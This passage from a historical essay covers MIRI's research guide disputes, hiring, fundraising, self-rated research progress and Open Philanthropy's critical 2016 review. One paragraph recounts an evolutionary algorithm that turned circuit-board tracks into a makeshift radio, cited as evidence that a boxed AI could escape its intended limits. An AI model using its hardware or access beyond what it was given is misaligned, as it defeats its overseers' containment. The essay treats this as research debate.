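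Kaj Sotala, who had some sympathy with both sides, found a gap in the comparison. Shannon may not have needed the programming tricks of 1950, but he knew that chess is a game in which two players take turns moving pieces on a board. If he had looked for a general method of winning any game, including football and tag, he would probably have found nothing useful. Sotala worried that MIRI might be in that position. For example, it could spend years defining friendliness within one theory of rational choice, and then practical AI research could show that the theory was the wrong way to think about decisions.

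He meant the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few consistency rules acts as if it were maximising the average value of some numerical score. The guide relied on this theory throughout, but in the same thread Soares put the chance that it would prove inadequate at about 15 per cent, which made it hard for him to dismiss Sotala's example as far-fetched.

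Soares agreed with Sotala that nobody should attempt this research without understanding computation and logic, but he thought those were the equivalent of the rules of chess. Textbooks on modern AI mostly taught ways of getting good behaviour out of narrow systems, which he compared to the assembly languages of the 1950s. He would have liked MIRI to try several approaches at once, but its team was too small, and he knew of others, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who were looking at topics closer to existing AI.

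Sotala has the better argument. Poe and Shannon knew the rules of chess equally well, and both knew what it meant to win. MIRI was still trying to define its problem and what would count as solving it, so it could not be sure which facts about real AI were mere technique and which were part of the problem itself. But Sotala's argument does not show that the textbook would have helped, since the AI methods of 2014 might have been misleading too. Soares's narrower claim, that a reader could follow MIRI's papers without the textbook, was well supported.

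The argument continued when Soares posted the technical agenda that December. One reader said that engineers had learned to build longer bridges and better aircraft by combining theory with experiment, even after they knew the basic physics. Soares agreed that experiments were necessary, including at the start, when they help people find the right questions. But he did not think existing systems were close enough to general intelligence for work on them to have a high chance of mattering later.

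The commenter Mark_Friedenbach doubted that intelligence has an ideal form at all. He saw it as a process that keeps producing and testing rules of thumb, and thought its generality came from the way it changes. If so, theorists may have no equivalent of perfect chess to describe. Soares replied that anyone who understood such a process well enough to build it should also be able to say how to build it with unlimited computing power, and that he had seen no account that would work reliably. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to understand intelligence, but it has less force against people who build systems by trial and error without understanding them.

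Soares himself cited an experimental result when the anonymous commenter suggested keeping an AI safe by giving it no means of acting on the world. In 2002, two researchers reported that an evolutionary algorithm they had set to design an oscillator had instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares took this as a warning that a capable system will use its hardware in ways nobody planned. The example supports his argument well, but it also supports the other side's, because people learned of the trick by building the device and observing it.

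### The textbook's return and the later notices

Soares told the anonymous commenter that he might well add the textbook, and another reader later reported that it was back, near the bottom of the list. The basics now include an entry on AI, in which Soares calls knowledge of the field important "to put this work in context". This is a smaller concession than it seems, because he had already said during the dispute that such knowledge was useful for context and had denied only that it was a prerequisite.

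MIRI made few other changes. Replying to *Question*, a LessWrong post asking for a newer reading list on corrigibility, a MIRI staff member listed the only major ones since mid-2015. These included the addition of textbooks on statistics and the theory of machine learning, and of the machine learning agenda that MIRI adopted in 2016. The new books were not a clear victory for the critics, because the guide recommends the statistics for people working on that agenda, not for the six older topics.

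Notices at the top and in the introduction of the guide record how it fell out of use.

| Date | What MIRI told readers |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | The guide covers the agent foundations agenda, and MIRI now has a second one on machine learning |
| March 2019 | The guide has had only light updates since 2015; programmers should apply for workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs, with no need to know MIRI's research first |
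| June 2022 | MIRI is hiring less and has stopped running the workshops; newcomers should start with other guides, and can contact Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, or post on LessWrong |

MIRI did not keep its promise of regular updates, and by 2019 it no longer treated the reading list as the normal way for programmers to join. Even some of its theorists had joined without working through the list. Scott Garrabrant, who joined in 2015, later wrote that he had read almost none of the recommended books. He also advised people to talk to someone at MIRI before spending two years learning all the mathematics in order to apply for a job there.

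None of this settles whether Soares or his critics were right about what a theorist should study. The web page's maintainers may have neglected it only because they were busy, and the 2019 advice was for engineers, who would be doing different work. MIRI's *2018 Update* described the older theoretical problems as still a major focus, alongside its newer research. For people who wanted to study those problems, the 2019 notice still recommended mathematics, in particular Garrabrant's exercises on fixed point theorems, which concern functions that map some point to itself.

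The critics can draw more support from MIRI's recruiting. In 2014 Soares described the shortest path to a research job as working through the reading, attending local workshops and then proving oneself at MIRI's own workshops. Less than five years later, MIRI was inviting software engineers who had done none of the reading.

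## Hiring, money and results after the handover

In 2015 MIRI found its new researchers mostly through its own events and collaborators. MIRI (2015) announced three of them on 31 August, the last day of its summer fundraiser. Two started that year, and the third deferred.

### From three researchers to six

| Researcher | Start date | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015, before the handover | Mathematics PhD from UC Berkeley; applied machine learning in industry |
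| Jessica Taylor | 1 August 2015 | Master's in computer science from Stanford, where she studied machine learning |
| Andrew Critch | 1 September 2015 | Mathematics PhD from UC Berkeley; former algorithmic stock trader |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | Mathematics PhD from UCLA |
| Mihály Bárász | Announced for autumn 2015, then deferred to 2016 | Former Google engineer with a master's in mathematics |

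By MIRI's count, its core team grew from three people to six during the year. In January it consisted of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. LaVictoire joined in March, and Soares was no longer counted after he became director in June. Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant joined later.

MIRI held six workshops that summer and sponsored a three-week fellows programme, which it had designed with the Center for Applied Rationality to teach mathematicians and AI researchers how to work on alignment. MIRI said these events led directly to its job offers to Garrabrant and Bárász. Garrabrant impressed Soares at the fellows programme, posted many results on the agent foundations forum, and worked for MIRI as a paid associate before joining full time.

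MIRI already knew the others too. Bárász had attended its earliest workshops and was lead author of the paper on programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months, and Critch was a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. Hiring this way let MIRI see how people worked before it employed them, but it also limited the number of candidates. MIRI acknowledged in *2017 in review* (2018) that it used to require an "extremely close fit" in research taste.

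After the summer fundraiser, MIRI also began paying its research associates, who worked at other institutions. One was Kaj Sotala, who had questioned Soares's comparison between alignment and chess. MIRI took on three interns, and two of them turned old results into papers, which eased the shortage of writers Soares had complained about in June.

### The 2015 fundraisers

MIRI (2015) set five targets for its summer drive and told donors what each would pay for. This replaced its usual format, in which large donors matched other people's gifts up to a single target.

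| Target | What MIRI said it would do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Keep a twelve-month runway, continue current work and hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Expand to about ten core researchers and start side projects |
| $1.5 million | Employ someone to recruit top mathematicians, and make better job offers |
| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, hold specialised conferences and extend the runway |
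| $6 million | Set up several research groups with very different approaches to alignment |

The largest target would have paid for the second team that Soares had mentioned as a possibility in June. He explained the two smallest targets in more detail in MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015). MIRI already expected to have five researchers by September. It could grow to six to eight with $250,000 and to about ten with $500,000, which he thought was the most it could manage in the near term without a much larger recruitment effort.

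The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, according to *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser*. This beat MIRI's previous record by more than $200,000, partly because it received more gifts between $5,000 and $50,000. MIRI had passed its second target, but it ended the year with six researchers, the bottom of the range it had given for the first target.

MIRI later described the growth plan as covering both 2015 and 2016, and it had not promised donors ten researchers by December. Bárász would have brought the total to seven. But in March 2017, a year and a half after the fundraiser, MIRI still had only seven research fellows and assistant fellows, and it expected to reach ten within three or four months.

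Since donors had given what MIRI asked for, the delay suggests that suitable people were harder to find than money. Soares came to distrust the distinction between a shortage of talent and a shortage of money. Writing as So8res in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, he imagined MIRI offering $50,000 a year for a world-class researcher and finding nobody. A higher salary might solve what could be called a talent shortage.

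MIRI's side projects also moved slowly. With $500,000, it had planned to hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, to build tools for studying programs that reason about similar programs. By March 2017 it had hired none and had postponed the search for at least another six months, though an intern had done some of the work. It also replaced a planned visiting scholar programme with a series of talks and workshops in 2016, which brought in more than fifty researchers for shorter visits.

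MIRI ran a second fundraiser in December 2015, and its published totals differ. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) reported $351,298 from 175 donors, a MIRI newsletter reprinted by the Future of Life Institute (2016) reported $351,411 from 176, and MIRI's review of the year reported $328,148. MIRI warned that it often made small corrections to its donation records, which could easily explain the difference between the first two totals. The review's total is about $23,000 lower, which is harder to explain that way. By any of these figures, MIRI passed its first winter target, $150,000 to hold steady, but missed its second, $450,000 to maintain its growth rate.

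MIRI received $1,584,109 in contributions in 2015, 28 per cent more than in 2014, according to the review. In January 2016 MIRI had put the total at about $1.3 million. The larger figure included $166,943 from the Future of Life Institute and a single anonymous gift of $219,000. MIRI had lost a major supporter, Peter Thiel.

For the following year Soares planned to spend about $1,825,000, where MIRI had previously raised and spent about $1 million a year. The plan had five parts:

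- $700,000 for existing researchers and associates
- $475,000 for administrative staff, including Soares himself
- $250,000 for rent and other running costs
- $250,000 for workshops and other research events
- $150,000 for new researchers

The last sum would probably not have covered four more researchers for a full year, so MIRI does not seem to have expected a team of ten for most of 2016. Soares said, though, that the amount could change a lot depending on when people started.

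### How the June forecasts turned out

Most of what Soares had forecast in June came true. Taylor arrived on time, and the summer events went ahead. MIRI also announced three more researchers, two of whom started in 2015, so his forecast of a handful of new hires was right only on a generous reading.

His forecast of a small handful of peer-reviewed papers and a larger handful of technical reports was close. MIRI's review lists four conference papers, two workshop papers, a journal article and six technical reports. Only two of the conference papers presented research done in 2015, so the list is better evidence of how fast MIRI was clearing its backlog than of what the new team had found.

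His forecast that MIRI would probably be short of funds again by the end of the year was partly right. MIRI entered 2016 with more than a year of runway, but its planned spending exceeded its 2015 income. It calculated that a team of about ten would need close to $2 million a year by mid-2017. It raised $2,285,200 in 2016, meeting the financial goal before the hiring goal.

Soares had also hoped for more and better publications from 2016. MIRI placed two papers that year at a leading conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and called this moderate but not great progress towards publishing in elite venues. It then came to value publication less. By October 2016, Soares considered the time spent writing up results one of MIRI's main mistakes that year, and from early 2017 the institute kept many of its results private.

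### MIRI's rating of its research

Soares rated the progress of 2015 early the following year, and MIRI published the ratings that summer.

| Area | Progress expected | Progress made |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (reasoning by an agent inside its environment) | Modest | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest |
| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | Modest | Limited |
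| Value specification, including value learning | Limited | Limited |

Soares was grading his own institute, and he had not published his expectations beforehand. MIRI promised to do that only from 2017. The low mark for error tolerance makes the grades somewhat more credible, because corrigibility was a mid-level priority in 2015 and MIRI admitted that the problem might be less tractable than it had thought.

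The highest mark was largely for a new way of dividing the problem of logical uncertainty. A good reasoner's probabilities should respect the logical relations it knows about. For example, if a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two results should add to no more than 1. They should also reflect patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, the reasoner should expect 3 and 8 to appear equally often, even without a proof. MIRI's researchers found an algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible.

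In 2016 Garrabrant found a single method, called logical induction, that met both requirements. It assigns probabilities to statements much as a market sets prices, so that no trader in a certain large class can make unlimited profits by betting against them. MIRI called it possibly its most significant technical result to date. This was a clear success for Soares's hiring policy, at least by MIRI's own standards, since he had recruited Garrabrant partly through the summer fellows programme.

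In decision theory, Critch proved that programs with limited computing resources can also cooperate by reading each other's code. Sam Eisenstat, whom MIRI later hired, disproved Garrabrant's conjecture about what would follow if an agent acted differently, and then disproved a revised version. Soares had said MIRI could rely on this kind of mathematical feedback.

In Vingean reflection, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used proof-checking software to show how each system in an endless chain could trust the next, provided that the systems could not keep passing a task on forever. This partly addressed the difficulty that Gödel's theorem raises for an AI designing its successor.

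### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser now worked, gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. It had examined five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. Four technical advisers, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, reviewed the written work, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

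Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It compared the work reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its reviewer found technically impressive. Logical induction was one of the five results, but MIRI had not yet written it up, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

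The advisers also doubted that the agenda mattered much. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. This criticism has held up well, as has the similar concern Wei Dai raised in a question to Soares. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI had little experience with machine learning and that the way it communicated had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

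At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI had favoured work by its newer staff, so that the reviewers could judge what an additional researcher would contribute. Open Philanthropy then decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. MIRI had six at the end of 2015, so the new hires would have given Soares the team of about ten that he wanted.

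Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement. MIRI had worked on the alignment problem for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess the results. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the problem early and in detail, and thought that support would bring more people and more varied approaches into the field.

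Soares accepted that the write-up was "definitely quite critical, and not an endorsement". He said Open Philanthropy's doubts about the agenda rested on complicated reasoning that neither side had yet had time to explain, and that many of the disagreements came from different mathematical intuitions that were hard to put into words.

Gregory Lewis, a participant in the same discussion, found this more worrying than reassuring. He could hardly imagine a fairer review, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. He thought it more likely that MIRI was on the wrong track, or not doing much good research, than that the reviewers had failed to understand it. He also asked why MIRI had not submitted the papers that academics would rate most highly. Soares replied that Open Philanthropy had asked for the most important results of 2015, and MIRI had chosen on that basis.

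This answers the question about the choice of papers but not Lewis's main objection. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had far more time to discuss the work. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against MIRI. But most donors could spend far less time on the work than Dewey's 100 hours, so they had little except MIRI's own word that the research was going well.

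Open Philanthropy did not lose interest. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI another $3,750,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

### Later changes

MIRI slowed its hiring in 2016 and gave about half of its research effort to a new agenda, led by Taylor, on aligning systems similar to present-day machine learning. Taylor and LaVictoire had left by mid-2017, according to Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI cut back the agenda that year because it seemed less tractable than MIRI's other work. Critch also left in 2017. Garrabrant stayed until June 2024, when the whole agent foundations team left to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such research producing significant results in time.

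In 2023 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, became chief executive and Soares became president. MIRI quoted Soares as saying that this largely confirmed how things already worked, and that Bourgon was better placed to use the political openings created by growing awareness of AI. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the leadership change coincided with MIRI making public communication and policy change its top priority. Soares was still president in October 2026, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). He had recently said on a podcast that humanity probably had less than ten years left, though he did not think this was inevitable. He wanted countries to treat a rogue superintelligent AI as at least as serious a threat as nuclear weapons.
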